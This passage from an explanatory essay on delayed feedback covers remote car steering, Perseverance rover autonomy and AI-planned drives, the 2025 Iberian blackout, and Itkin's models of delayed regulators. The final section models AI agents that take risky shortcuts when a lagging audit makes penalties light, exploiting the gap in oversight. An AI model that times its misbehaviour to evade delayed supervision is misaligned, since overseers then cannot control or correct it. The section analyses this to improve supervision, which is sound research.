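rate of change of heading = −(v/l) × (k₁ × offset τ seconds ago + k₂ × heading τ seconds ago)

Here v is the speed, l is the wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles), τ is the delay, and k₁ and k₂ are the gains.

With gains chosen for a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car returned to the line, but at a delay of 1 second the same gains made it swing from side to side in growing curves. Other gains would have kept it stable at 1 second. Ji and colleagues show that if the designer picks the gains that bring the car back fastest at a given delay, the loop stays stable until the delay is about 2.5 times as long, or 1.26 seconds in this case. But they note that a human driver may not steer with those gains.

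The stability of a remotely driven car depends on how far it travels during the delay, measured in wheelbases. A car with a 2.5-metre wheelbase and a one-second delay covers one wheelbase at 9 km/h and more than five at 50 km/h. Halving the speed therefore helps stability as much as halving the delay, and a remote driver whose connection gets worse can compensate by slowing down.

### Why waiting restores stability

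Ji and colleagues then kept the one-second delay and the gains that had failed, but switched the steering controller on and off at regular intervals, and the car returned to the line. This method, called act-and-wait control, is an automatic version of what Ferrell's operators did. While the controller is off, the wheels point straight ahead. The waiting period must be at least as long as the delay, and the acting period must be no longer than the waiting period.

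The simple loop from the first section shows why this works. Let the delay be 1 second and the gain 1.8 per second. The gain times the delay is 1.8, which is over the limit of 1.57, so the loop is unstable if the controller acts all the time. Now let the controller wait for one second and act for one second, starting with an error of 1 metre:

1. During the first second the controller does nothing, and the error stays at 1 metre.
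2. During the next second the controller acts on measurements that are one second old. All of them come from the waiting period, so they all show an error of 1 metre. The controller corrects at a steady 1.8 metres per second, and the error ends at −0.8 metres.
3. The controller waits again. By the time it next acts, its measurements show the whole effect of the last correction, and it responds to −0.8 metres.

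Each round multiplies the error by −0.8, so it shrinks to 0.64 metres, then to −0.51, and dies out. A controller that acts continuously keeps correcting an error that its earlier commands have already removed, because feedback on those commands hasn't arrived yet. The waiting period prevents this. In general, when the controller acts for as long as it waits, each round multiplies the error by (1 − kτ). The stability limit on kτ is then 2 instead of 1.57, and a gain of 1/τ removes the error in a single round. Shorter acting periods allow higher gains, since each correction lasts for less time.

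The car needs two rounds of acting and waiting because both its offset and its heading have to return to zero. In the simulation at 9 km/h with a one-second delay, the car returned to the line in 4 seconds with the best act-and-wait gains, compared with about 10 seconds with the best gains without waiting. In this simulation, the act-and-wait controller was faster despite being off half the time because it could safely make much stronger corrections.

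### What the waiting costs

The car keeps moving while the controller waits. If its heading is off by 3 degrees at 50 km/h, it drifts about 70 centimetres sideways in one second. The controller may also take longer to respond to something new. If a gust hits the car just as a one-second acting period begins, the controller spends that period acting on older measurements and the next second waiting. It first responds to the gust after two seconds, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled 28 metres. A controller that acts all the time would respond after one second.

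The fastest act-and-wait gains also tolerate smaller increases in delay or speed. With equal waiting and acting periods, they fail if either rises by more than about 35%, whereas the fastest gains without waiting tolerate an increase of about 150%. Even the 35% is optimistic for a connection that slows down unexpectedly, because the calculation assumes that the waiting period lengthens with the delay, so the controller would have to know the new delay. Ji and colleagues leave the case of an unknown delay to future work.

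Waiting does far more harm when a system's error grows by itself. In theory, act-and-wait control can stabilise such a system at any delay, because the limit in the first section applies only to controllers with fixed settings. But in the earlier example, the error doubles every 10 seconds and the delay is 30 seconds. If the controller waits for 30 seconds and then acts for 30, its gain has to be right to within 1.6%. Even with the perfect gain, the error grows to 11 times its starting size before it disappears.

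Ji and colleagues suggest that act-and-wait control could assist a human driver, since it needs no change to the original controller, but they have not tested it with people. A driver whose steering wheel stopped working every other second might turn it harder, which would raise the gain. The simulation also covered only a straight path at a constant, very low speed.

### Acting on a forecast

Another approach is to estimate where the car is now and steer by that estimate. The Smith predictor, Otto Smith's controller from the first section, does this by sending each command both to the car and to a model of the car, which calculates the effect immediately. The controller then steers by the modelled position without waiting for the camera. When a picture arrives, the controller compares the car's position in it with the position the model had calculated for the moment the picture was taken,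 and adds any difference to its current estimate.

The difference is zero if the model and the assumed delay are exactly right and nothing disturbs the car. Engineers can also show the forecast to a human driver by drawing the car's estimated present position on the screen.

In a simple case, a fast control loop becomes unstable when the car responds more than twice as strongly as the model predicts. Suppose the car is 1 metre off the line and the controller corrects quickly. If the car moves only half as far as predicted, perhaps because the road is slippery, half a metre of error remains. The camera shows this error one delay later, and the next correction reduces it to a quarter of a metre, so the car slowly returns to the line. If the car instead moves 2.2 metres for every metre predicted, the first correction leaves it 1.2 metres off on the other side, the next leaves it 1.44 metres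 off on the original side, and the error keeps growing.

An error in the assumed delay causes trouble more easily. If the picture is older than the controller assumes, the car in it has not yet responded to the latest command. The controller then adds another command, as if the first had been too weak. With a predictor, the simple loop stays stable if the assumed delay is wrong by no more than the correction time 1/k. Without one, the whole delay has to stay below 1.57 correction times. A predictor can therefore handle a long delay if the delay is predictable, so it suits a steady radio link much better than a busy mobile network.

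The predictor forecasts only how the car responds to commands. It can't forecast that a pedestrian will step into the road, so the remote driver finds out only after the delay. Act-and-wait control has the same weakness. With either method, a remotely driven car still needs an onboard system that can brake by itself.

### Driving on Mars

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, and a radio signal takes 12.5 minutes to cover that distance. At that distance, an operator on Earth who moved a rover and waited to see the result would wait at least 25 minutes each time. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the Perseverance rover, reports in *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) that Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes on 19 June 2025. Making the same drive in 10-metre steps, with a wait after each, would have added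 more than 17 hours of waiting to the driving time.

NASA therefore divides the work as Ferrell and Sheridan suggested. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Planners on Earth study images of the terrain and data on the rover's condition. They sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send it to the rover to carry out. They also decide how much freedom the rover gets. In the driving mode that Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* calls "Avoid All", the rover chooses its own way around obstacles.

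The on-board software that does this is called ENav. According to *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020), it builds a height map of the ground from pairs of images taken by two cameras, then selects the best manoeuvre for moving the rover safely toward its goal. Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* gives ENav's range as up to 50 feet, or 15 metres. If the software finds no safe way forward, the rover can stop and wait for new instructions with little danger.

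The team tested this division of labour before relying on it. *MLNav* (2022) describes the last trial drive, on the mission's 122nd Martian day. The planners ordered the rover to drive about 30 metres north to a goal they had placed behind a rock to block the straight route, and the rover found its own way round.

A Mars rover can wait many hours for a new plan without causing instability. The rocks don't move and a parked rover stays where the planners last saw it, so their approval is still valid when it arrives. The timetable, however, goes out of date, because conditions on Mars are unpredictable and activities can take more or less time than planned. Until October 2023, Perseverance's ground team fixed the time of each activity in advance. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, describe the software that now adjusts the schedule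 on the rover to match actual conditions and durations. It has significantly reduced the rover's idle time. According to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026), it has raised scientific productivity by more than 10%.

### How much the rover does alone

More than 90% of Perseverance's journey relied on autonomous driving, according to Hiro Ono, a JPL researcher and the lead author of a paper on the rover's autonomy. Gough (2026), in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, compares this with about 5% for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity. On 11 October 2026, Perseverance reached 45.22 kilometres, passing Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world. Perseverance took five and a half years to drive that far, while Opportunity took almost fifteen to set its record. Autonomy accounts for only part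 of the difference, because Opportunity ran on solar power and Perseverance runs on plutonium.

The 90% refers to distance, and gives little idea of how many important decisions the rover makes. People still choose where it goes and why. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reports that the rover's longest drive without human review, as of 2023, was 700 metres. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a proposal for more adaptable spacecraft, says that the longest such drives are still in the hundreds of metres, and that rovers have much less autonomy in using their arms and taking samples than in driving.

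Rovers also depend on people when something goes wrong. In 2005 Opportunity got stuck in a ripple of sand, and engineers on Earth needed 39 Martian days to analyse the problem, plan an escape and drive it out. A height map is a poor guide to this kind of hazard because, as *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out, ground that looks passable by its shape can still be soft or make the wheels slip. The paper's remedy is to train software to estimate how easily a rover can cross different terrain, and to use those estimates alongside the height map.

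Newer software is taking over some of the remaining checks. Gough quotes Mark Maimone, who helps lead the team that operates Perseverance, as saying that the newest software lets the rover check its position mid-drive against maps made from orbit. The next obstacle is sun glare in the cameras, which forces the rover to park by mid-afternoon when it is heading toward the Sun.

### Routes planned by AI

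In December 2025, JPL used Anthropic's AI model Claude to plan routes for the Perseverance rover, a job human planners normally do. The rover drove 210 metres along these routes on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model also wrote the commands.

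Before sending the commands, JPL's engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Compatibility doesn't guarantee that the route is a good one, because the simulation may leave out hazards such as loose sand. The engineers had time for these checks because the rover was parked, much as a software developer can read a coding agent's plan before letting it start.

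The AI model replaced the planner in the slow loop and left the fast loop unchanged. Perseverance still used its own cameras to evaluate possible paths as it drove, so it had some protection against a badly placed waypoint. The two drives show that a model can plan a usable route, but they make up only about 1% of the distance Perseverance has covered, which is too little to estimate how often such a model would make a serious mistake.

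Planning by AI could reduce the work for people on Earth, which on some missions is a tighter limit than the signal delay. NASA scientists have proposed a lunar rover called Endurance that would drive 2,000 kilometres in four years. Although a signal takes only seconds to reach the Moon and return, the *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025) rules out both steering from Earth and supervision by computers on the ground, because the rover has to travel at about 1 kilometre per hour and communication relays are available only part of the time. If people set a waypoint every 100 metres, as they usually do on Mars, they would have to choose 20,000, or about 14 a day for four years.

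## Manual voltage control in the Iberian blackout of 2025

A power grid cannot stop and wait while its operators decide what to do, as a Mars rover can. On 28 April 2025 the voltage in Spain's grid rose faster than its operators could bring it down, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in less than 90 seconds. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity. Spain's operators manually switched some of the equipment that lowers voltage, and some accounts blame the manual switching for the collapse.

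### Fast and slow controls

Grid operators have to keep frequency and voltage within limits. Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes per second, which is 50 in Europe. It is nearly the same throughout a connected grid, and it drops when people use more power than the generators supply. Automatic controls respond within seconds, and if the frequency drops too far, they cut off some customers. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, differs from place to place, so operators have to control it with equipment near the problem.

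Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains for readers without technical training. Coils and capacitors take in energy and give it back twice in every cycle of the current. The exchange averages out to zero, but it affects the voltage. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. A transmission line does both at once:

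reactive power a line adds to the grid = c × voltage² − b × current²

Here b and c are constants that depend on the line. If the current falls by 20%, the line absorbs 36% less reactive power, and the voltage goes up.

Several kinds of equipment can absorb excess reactive power. The generator in a conventional power station has an automatic regulator that adjusts its reactive power smoothly as the voltage changes. Wind and solar plants can do something similar with their inverters, the electronics that connect them to the grid. But Spain's rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so a solar plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already too high. Operators can also connect shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage in steps because each one is either on or off.

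Conference slides from ESIG, an association of grid engineers, list switching lines, reactors and capacitors and adjusting transformers as manual actions. Generators and some electronic equipment respond automatically. At Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, people decided when to switch the reactors. In France, according to Bialek, about half of the reactors can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly. Spain had a slow human control loop around a fast automatic one, and it depended on power stations to handle anything that happened within seconds.

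### The oscillations around midday

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that the panel's chairs came from two grid operators the blackout had not affected. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. The briefing slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), date the first significant voltage variations to 10:30 on the morning of the blackout.

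Wind and solar plants, mostly in the south-west, were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity. Bialek reports that only ten conventional power stations were regulating voltage automatically, few of them in the south-west. The number was lower than usual because of a fire at one plant. The operators told another plant to connect, but the blackout happened before it could.

At 12:03, voltage, frequency and power flows in Spain and Portugal began to oscillate at 0.63 Hz, and did so for about five minutes. Investigators traced the oscillation to the controls of a renewable plant. A slower oscillation, at 0.21 Hz, began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes. During it, generators in Spain and Portugal sped up as those in eastern Europe slowed down, and vice versa.

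A single swing took 1.6 seconds in the earlier oscillation and 4.8 seconds in the later one, too short for anyone to counter by hand. The operators instead changed the conditions that let the swings continue. They reconnected ten transmission lines, reduced exports to France, set a direct-current link to France to carry constant power, and disconnected some reactors because the voltage had dipped. These measures followed a protocol shared by the French and Spanish operators, and they damped the oscillations.

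All of these measures except the change to the direct-current link also raised the voltage. With more lines in service and less power to export, each line carried less current and absorbed less reactive power, and the disconnected reactors absorbed none. Even so, by 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts (kV), within the Spanish limit of 435 kV.

### The last 84 seconds

From 12:32:00 the voltage climbed at many points in the grid. Over the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) and absorbed proportionately less reactive power. Smaller plants producing 208 MW disconnected or cut their output for unknown reasons. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels switched off. From about 12:32:20 the voltage at a substation near Granada rose particularly steeply. Equipment then began to trip,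 meaning that protective devices disconnected it. The times given by ENTSO-E and Bialek agree to within a second.

| Time | Event | Seconds since 12:32:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW | 57 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, with 727 MW | 76 |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, with 928 MW | 77 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 79 |
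| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 81 |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | 84 |

Each loss raised the voltage in two ways. The plant stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output also absorbed less reactive power because they now carried less current. The higher voltage then tripped more plants. The Badajoz plants tripped 19 seconds after the Granada transformer, and the next 928 MW tripped one second later.

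Many of these trips should not have happened, because plants are supposed to stay connected while the voltage is below 435 kV, and Spain's transmission voltage remained below that until 12:33:18. At some plants, protective devices were set to act too early. Elsewhere, voltage was poorly controlled in the local networks that link plants to the transmission grid. The panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips at 12:33:17.

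As the grid lost generation, its frequency fell, and automatic systems in both countries began disconnecting customers. Disconnecting customers is the right response to a power shortage, but here it worsened the overvoltage, because their equipment had been absorbing reactive power and their demand had kept the lines loaded. Bialek adds that blocking these cuts would not have prevented the blackout.

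### Could faster operators have stopped it?

heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* concludes that manual switching of the reactors was far too late for such a fast sequence of events. According to ENTSO-E, operators had about 58% of the reactors' capacity connected at 12:32 and could not connect the rest in time, because manual switching needs processing time. The briefing slides do not give this time in seconds, but the operators' other tasks that day give a rough idea of what people could do.

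| Task for the operators | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Damp the oscillation that began at 12:03 | About 5 minutes | Oscillation ended |
| Damp the oscillation that began at 12:19 | About 3 minutes | Oscillation ended |
| Reconnect reactors after the oscillations | 10 minutes | 58% of capacity in use by 12:32 |
| Connect the remaining reactors as the voltage rose | 57 seconds before the first large trip | Not in time |
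| Stop the cascade after the first large trip | 22 seconds before Spain and Portugal fell out of step | Not in time |

An operator who noticed the steep voltage rise near Granada the moment it began would have had 37 seconds to understand it, choose a suitable reactor and connect it. Someone might conceivably have managed this for one reactor, but no grid can rely on it. Before the rise, the operators had little reason to hurry, because the voltage was within limits.

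Operators left 42% of the reactor capacity unconnected, but they had not necessarily been slow in the preceding ten minutes. Connecting every reactor at 12:25 would have lowered a voltage that was already acceptable, just after two oscillations, and a lower voltage makes oscillations harder to damp.

It is more reasonable to ask why nobody acted earlier in the day. In Strategic Energy Europe, the engineering expert Jorge Antonio González Sánchez says that voltage had fluctuated for days and again from 9:30 that morning, and that the operator failed to anticipate the problem or correct it in time. Slides on Bialek's analysis from Cambridge Judge Business School (2026) also describe the rise in voltage as "NOT unexpected". They attribute the slow response to manual reactors and to transformers with built-in delays. They give other reasons why the response was inadequate, including that too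 few power stations were regulating voltage and that those doing so absorbed too little reactive power.

pv magazine reports that the operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and the amount generators supplied. The inner loop they relied on was working badly, and reacting faster would not have helped them notice.

### Competing explanations

The Spanish government published its findings in June 2025 and blamed both Red Eléctrica and the power stations. As pv magazine reports, the minister responsible, Sara Aagesen, said the grid had too little automatic voltage control and generators had absorbed less reactive power than expected. The government's committee also found that some plants had disconnected "in an apparently improper manner", according to Balkan Green Energy News.

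In its statement on the panel's final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) denies any fault and points to the oscillations, at least nine incorrect disconnections, and conventional power stations that did not meet their legal duty to control voltage. It argues that the rules require a grid to withstand any single failure, whereas this one suffered at least nine. But a rising voltage can trip many plants at once, so these failures were not independent.

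The company also cites simulations, run by panel members from outside Red Eléctrica, in which the blackout does not happen if those power stations absorb more reactive power. This is good evidence that their shortfall mattered, but it does not rule out other causes, because extra absorption from another source might also have prevented the blackout. Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade.

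Red Eléctrica (2025) maintains that the reactors worked correctly but, as static equipment, could not make up for the regulation missing from the power stations. Reactors do work in steps, but they need not be switched by a person, as the French ones show. The company's 2026 statement does not mention the reactors, although the panel lists their manual operation among the causes.

The generating companies blame Red Eléctrica's planning. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Marina Serrano, president of their association Aelec, says the operator ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes mainly from conventional power stations. She adds that it had ignored repeated warnings about voltage control. Red Eléctrica replies that every analysis had shown the grid meeting the legal safety criteria. Both claims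 can be true if those criteria did not cover a fast rise in voltage. How many power stations to run is also a human decision, but planners make it hours ahead, with time to check it.

The panel found no single root cause and did not assign liability. It found that several large generators met their reactive power targets less than the required 75% of the time, and that Spain had no financial penalty for this. Renewable plants made matters worse by keeping their reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, although the rules at the time required this. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that the "key phenomenon" was ineffective voltage control. The panel rejected the popular explanation that the grid had too few heavy spinning generators, whose inertia steadies the frequency.

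Bialek notes that Portugal had no voltage problems until Spain's collapse brought it down. Portugal's renewable plants above 1 MW help to regulate voltage, but the country also has a tighter voltage limit, so comparing it with Spain can't isolate the effect of automatic regulation. The comparison does fit the panel's view that Spain lacked effective voltage control.

Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, has not yet decided who broke the rules. It opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and the power companies in April 2026. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the regulator had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements, by 3 December 2026.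 Only three of the cases concern "very serious" infringements, including those against Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, and the power company Iberdrola.

### Did delay make the grid unstable?

The grid became unstable in the strict sense, because rising voltage caused plants to disconnect, which raised the voltage further. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, calls this "a voltage runaway". The operators' delay did not create the runaway, which could have happened with nobody in the control room. The operators were in the position of a watcher who has to step in before a runaway does harm, and their delay left them unable to.

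If delay had caused the instability, late corrections would have made the voltage swing further each time, as Haise's did with the nose of the Enterprise. But the voltage settled between the oscillations and the final rise, and the panel did not list growing swings from manual switching among the causes. Operators came closest to producing such swings with the reactors, which they disconnected when the voltage was low. Some were still disconnected when it became too high.

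Faster automatic action could probably have helped. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes a method that predicts which plants an overvoltage will trip and calculates fast changes in reactive power to prevent further trips. In simulations of four standard test grids, whenever the method classified such changes as feasible, they prevented further trips before the protective devices acted. The predictions also worked in a larger model that reproduces the mechanism of the blackout, but the paper does not show that the changes in reactive power would prevent trips there.

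A fast automatic system doesn't help if it responds to the wrong quantity. The emergency system was designed to respond to falling frequency. It cut demand within seconds, but this raised the voltage. Protective devices at some plants acted too quickly, disconnecting the plants instantly when a short built-in delay would have let a brief voltage spike pass.

### What moves to automatic control

The panel's recommendations would take people out of the fastest tasks. According to Power Magazine, they include automatic control of reactors, generators that respond to the voltage itself wherever possible, and emergency systems that detect rapid voltage changes. The panel also wants small solar units to stay connected through short periods of high voltage. It recommends that Spain keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, which would leave more room to correct the voltage before plants trip.

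Operators would keep the slower decisions, such as how much reactive power to hold in reserve, and would see the available reserve in real time. Engineers would check the settings of protective devices and investigate unexpected trips during normal operation, to find faults before an emergency. All these recommendations are voluntary.

Spain had already begun to change its rules. Strategic Energy Europe reports that a revised procedure of 12 June 2025 allowed renewable plants to help control voltage. On 17 March 2026 Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, began introducing a service in which it sends the plants targets in real time and they make the fast adjustments. Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*, reports that plants with a capacity of 15 gigawatts, out of a possible 32.5, had passed the tests for this service by 30 October. These plants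 can provide the service when needed, but not all of them do so continuously.

In the meantime, Red Eléctrica has scheduled more gas-fired power stations to keep the voltage stable. This is costly, and the CNMC found in October that the need for it was falling. By late November the Spanish cabinet had approved a decree updating the technical requirements for connecting to the grid, as Ingenieros.es' *El Gobierno actualiza los requisitos técnicos de conexión para reforzar la estabilidad* reports. Red Eléctrica said in March that many of the panel's recommendations were in place or under way, but did not say whether automatic control of reactors was among them.

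Restarting a grid after a blackout still takes considerable human judgement. Spain's transmission grid was not fully restored until about 4:00 the next morning. Several regions failed to restart on their own and had to draw power from their neighbours, and telephone failures at some companies slowed the work. The panel recommends realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years. According to González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, the CNMC criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination of the restart in October 2026 and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process.

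## A simulated regulator that responds late

Unlike the voltage in Spain's grid, learning programs can adapt to the people trying to control them. Suppose a company runs thousands of AI agents, penalises them for risky shortcuts, and sets the penalty by how common shortcuts were in last month's audit. After a month with few shortcuts, the penalty is light, so the agents take more. By the time an audit reveals this, shortcuts are widespread. The penalty then rises, and it stays heavy for a month after the agents have stopped.

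Itkin, an independent researcher, modelled this kind of supervision in two papers published in May 2026. In the first, the regulator's information is old but accurate. In the second, the regulator also relies on a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into types, sometimes incorrectly.

### Punishment based on old information

Let x be the share of agents that behave riskily. In the first model it changes as follows:

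rate of change of x at time t = x(1 − x) × [a − C × p(x(t − Δ))]

Here a is what an agent gains by behaving riskily instead of safely, C is what the agent loses if punished, and p is the probability of punishment, which depends on how common risky behaviour was Δ units of time ago. Risky behaviour spreads when the gain exceeds the expected loss from punishment and declines when it is smaller. The factor x(1 − x) suits a population whose members copy one another, since copying is fastest when both kinds of behaviour are common.

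The probability of punishment follows an S-shaped curve. It is low when risky behaviour is rare and high when it is common, and the sharpness, k, sets how steeply the probability rises in between. The population is in balance when the expected punishment equals the gain, which happens when the probability of punishment is a/C. The share of risky agents at that point is x*.

Near the balance point, small deviations obey the simple delay equation from the first section. The gain of the loop is C × x*(1 − x*) multiplied by the slope of the punishment curve, which is k × (a/C) × (1 − a/C). Dividing π/2 by this gain yields

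critical delay = π / (2 × k × a × x*(1 − x*) × (1 − a/C))

With a = 0.5, C = 1, k = 10 and x* = 0.5, the loop gain is 10 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, and the critical delay is about 2.5 time units. At that delay, the share of risky agents swings up and down once every ten units.

A sharper response (a higher k) lowers the critical delay because the regulator reacts more strongly to the same change. If the risky share rises from 50% to 55%, the probability of punishment rises from 50% to 62% when k is 10, and to 73% when k is 20. Doubling k halves the critical delay to 1.26.

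The critical delay also depends on a, the gain from risky behaviour. Itkin writes that it falls as a rises, for any a below C. But with x* held fixed, the formula gives the shortest critical delay when a is half of C. Above that, the critical delay lengthens again because the balance point moves onto the flatter upper part of the punishment curve, where the regulator's response changes less.

If k is zero, the regulator punishes at the same rate regardless of how common risky behaviour is. The loop has no gain, so it cannot oscillate, whatever the delay. Risky behaviour dies out if the expected punishment exceeds the benefit of taking the risk. A regulator with limited staff may not be able to sustain such a rate.

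Beyond the critical delay, the swings grow until they reach a steady size. Itkin proves this for every punishment curve of this type that has a balance point. The steady size is small just past the critical delay and increases with the delay. The balance point is unstable in the strict sense, but the population does not end up entirely risky.

### Three kinds of agent

The equation assumes a large population of identical agents. To test whether the effect survives in a less idealised setting, Itkin simulated 240 agents in six groups of 40, with many links inside each group and few between groups. At each step, an agent chose safe, moderate or risky behaviour. Riskier choices brought larger rewards, but also larger penalties if punished. The regulator averaged the riskiness of all agents' behaviour into an alarm level, and based the probability of punishment on the alarm level Δ steps earlier.

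Itkin compared three kinds of agent. Fixed agents chose at random with constant probabilities and ignored the regulator. Reactive agents followed a threshold rule based on the current signals and had no memory. Learning agents used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and updates it with experience. The table below gives the share of runs that Itkin classed as "runaway", with 50 runs for each combination.

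| Delay (steps) | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

"Runaway" means something milder here than in the Spanish grid. A run counts as runaway if the share of risky agents exceeds 40% at any moment in its second half. Averaged over that half, the share did not exceed 30% in any run, so these were large but bounded oscillations. The percentage of runs counted as runaway depends on the limit Itkin chose. For reactive agents at a delay of 20, it is 100% with a limit of 30% and 64% with a limit of 50%. Reactive agents remained the most sensitive to delay at every limit tested.

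Reactive agents provide the clearest evidence that delay alone can destabilise a population. Every run was stable without delay, and 90% were stable at a delay of two steps, but at three steps 62% ran away. The agents could see the same delayed alarm level that the regulator used, so they could judge their current risk of punishment fairly well. When the alarm was low, it made sense for each agent to take a risk, but they all did so at once, and the regulator noticed only several steps later.

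The result for learning agents is less clear, because even without delay only about 42% of their runs were stable. Delay made their existing tendency to oscillate much worse.

The fixed agents' perfect record was practically certain. They behaved riskily 8% of the time, so on average about 19 of the 240 agents were doing so, and a runaway required more than 96. Delay didn't affect them because they didn't respond to punishment, so prompt punishment could not have improved their behaviour either.

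Itkin concludes that learning protects against delay, because agents that remember past punishments are slower to exploit a low alarm. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate memory. The reactive agents shared a single threshold rule, which may have made them switch at about the same time, whereas the learning agents each had their own experience and acted at random 8% of the time. Giving reactive agents a range of thresholds would help separate the effect of memory from the effect of acting in unison.

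Sharper punishment made runaways more common, as the formula predicts. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, they rose from 16% of runs at k = 3 to 64% at k = 40. The increase was gradual, whereas the equation has a definite boundary. Itkin attributes this partly to random choices and to differences between parts of the network, which keep the agents from swinging together. A regulator approaching the limit might therefore see slowly worsening fluctuations and mistake them for normal variation.

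Itkin also let the regulator learn how hard to punish, from information that was just as old. At a delay of six steps, runaways fell from 32% to 20% of runs, while smaller oscillations rose from 32% to 40%. Each version had only 50 runs, so the drop in runaways could be due to chance.

### When delay does no harm

Whether delay destabilises a population depends on how the old information affects it. Alboszta and Miękisz, in *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*, compared two models of players who choose between two strategies. In one, players copy whichever strategy was doing better some time ago, and the population settles if the delay is short and oscillates if it is long, as in Itkin's equation. In the other, successful players have more offspring, who join the game after a delay, and the population settles however long the delay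 is.

In the copying model, old information determines which way the population moves and how fast, so the population keeps moving past the balance point until the delayed information shows that it has crossed. In the offspring model, newcomers pull the population toward a mix of strategies that is always closer to the balance point than the population was when their parents played, so the swings can't grow. Something similar may apply to supervision. A late order to hold risky actions at 5% of the total should do less damage than a late order to keep cutting them.

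Itkin also cites 2012 work by Ryota Iijima, who found a class of models in which delay never affects stability. Itkin accepts that the outcome depends on the model.

Delay also does less harm if part of the response is immediate. Ben-Khalifa, El-Azouzi and Hayel (2017), in *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays*, analysed a population in which some consequences of an action arrive at once and the rest after a fixed delay. If at least half arrive at once, no delay can destabilise it. Their formula can be applied to the earlier example, where the critical delay was 2.5:

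| Share of the regulator's response that is immediate | Critical delay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 3.8 |
| 40% | 8.2 |
| 50% or more | none |

The immediate part opposes the present error, and the late part cannot outweigh it when the immediate part is at least as strong. A company could therefore have an automatic check impose half the penalty straight away and leave the rest to the audit. Ben-Khalifa and colleagues also found no instability when the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which most consequences arrive early and a few arrive very late.

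### Punishing on the strength of wrong labels

So far, the regulator has known exactly what the agents did, but too late. In *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, Itkin (2026) used a similar population of 240 learning agents to represent people posting on a platform. Of these agents, 35% produced harmless content, 45% productive content and 20% dangerous content. The regulator could not see these types and had to rely on a classifier.

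The regulator was more likely to punish agents labelled dangerous by the classifier if they were "bridges", the 12% of agents that lie on the largest number of shortest paths between other agents. Bridges usually also have the most connections. In the main experiment, the regulator multiplied their probability of punishment by 1.35. This was meant to limit the spread of dangerous content between groups, but wrongly punishing a bridge could cut off useful exchange between them.

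Itkin measured the outcome in two ways. Overall usefulness is the average value of what all the agents produce. Governance loss adds up three costs, all concerned with how well the regulator does its job:

- the share of bridges that are dangerous but missed, times the share that are dangerous and behaving riskily
- the share of bridges wrongly labelled dangerous, times the share of all agents punished
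- the square of the average probability of punishment, which represents the cost of enforcement

| Classifier | Overall usefulness | Governance loss |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.213 | 0.039 |
| Moderate errors | 2.212 | 0.056 |
| Many false alarms | 2.216 | 0.088 |
| Many missed dangers | 2.211 | 0.057 |

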